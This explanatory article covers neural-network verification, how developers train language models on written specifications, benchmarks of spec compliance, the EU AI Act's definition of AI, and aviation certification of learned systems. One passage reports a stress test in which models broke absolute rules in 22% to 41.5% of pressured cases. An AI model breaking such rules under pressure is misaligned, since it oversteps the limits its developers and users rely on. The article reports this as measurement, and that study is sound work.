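Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. For each of 10,000 test photographs per network, a leading program had 1,000 seconds to determine whether any small change to the pixels could alter the label. It ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. One network labelled 83.5% of its photographs correctly. When each colour value could change by at most 2 steps out of 255, the program could prove for only 66.0% of the photographs that no permitted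 change would alter the correct label. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and the program could prove the same for 35.5% at that limit.

The verification programs can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, and one well-ranked program gave 94 such answers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

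Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size. DeepSeek-V4 has over 11,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. Someone also has to write the property as a formula, and a faster verifier would not remove that obstacle. This is possible for ACAS Xu because its five inputs have clear meanings. Nobody can write a formula for whether a photograph shows a cat, for the same reason that the three-pixel rule failed. Researchers instead prove that the label stays the same when a particular photograph is changed slightly, which they can do even when the label is wrong.

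### Written rules for language models

OpenAI addressed the goblins in Codex with a written instruction. Developers of language models now write at length about how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. Both include firm prohibitions and general guidance that requires judgement.

Developers turn such a document into behaviour by making training examples from it. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its own answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices become the labels used to train a reward model. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of its rules and reason about them before answering.

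Giving a model a written rule is different from running the rule as a program. When MYCIN's program tried a rule and found its conditions true, it always drew the conclusion. A sentence in the Model Spec influences a model through examples, which, like any labels, leave open what the model will do in other situations. Putting the sentence into the model's instructions gives it a more direct influence, but it still only changes the probabilities of the next tokens. A three-line program that deleted "goblin" from every answer would never miss one, but it would also ruin an answer about folklore. A model following an instruction can usually avoid that.

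*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well models follow their own developers' documents. For each developer, one model both wrote the responses and judged whether they complied. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. The ranking is weak evidence because the three documents make different demands and a model may overlook its own mistakes when judging. All three scored well below 1, even though self-judging may have favoured them.

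*BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure to break rules that the documents mark as absolute. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke such rules from the Model Spec in 41.5% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 31.7%. Two models whose developer had no part in writing the Model Spec broke the same rules less often, in 22.0% and 23.2% of cases. The test was designed to provoke violations, so these rates don't show how often users encounter them. They do suggest that a model's compliance depends on much more than whether its developer wrote the rules.

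Ordinary code can guarantee that a system follows a rule, but only if a computer can check when the rule applies. To enforce a ban on helping someone build a weapon, for example, the code would have to recognise when a question about fertiliser is really about a bomb, and nobody has managed to write that test by hand.

### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. This leaves out a payroll program, for example.

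Harder cases led the European Commission to publish its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025, with a final text dated 29 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*, the guidelines count logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques alongside machine learning. They exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction systems from the definition.

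The legal boundary therefore differs from the one between written and learned behaviour. People wrote every rule in MYCIN, but it would probably count as knowledge-based AI because it combined those rules to reach conclusions about new patients. The Stockfish of early 2020 also combined hand-written knowledge with a search, but it looks more like a classical heuristic. A program that predicts a shop's sales for tomorrow from last month's average gets its number from data, but it is probably too simple to count as AI. The European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and expects to revise them as new cases come up.

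Whether an AI system brings heavy duties under the Act depends mainly on how it is used, with separate categories for prohibited systems, high-risk systems and systems that must be transparent. Because of the exclusion, a fixed points formula that a manager wrote to screen job applicants may fall outside the Act even if it is as unfair as a trained model, though laws against discrimination still apply.

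To certify ordinary flight software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests have run it. They can't do this with a neural network's weights, because no single weight implements a requirement. Aviation regulators therefore treat learned components separately, and are working out what evidence about the data, the training and the finished model could be used instead.

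In Europe this work is still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed specifications for comment in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, generative AI and knowledge-based systems later, which would bring some systems with hand-written rules under the framework. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

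In a 2024 roadmap, the United States Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes components that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. The first kind is easier to assess because the network that engineers test is the one that flies. If its makers later retrain it to correct a fault, they must show again that it is safe, including in situations it used to handle correctly. EASA's first proposal covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, not systems that fly without human involvement.
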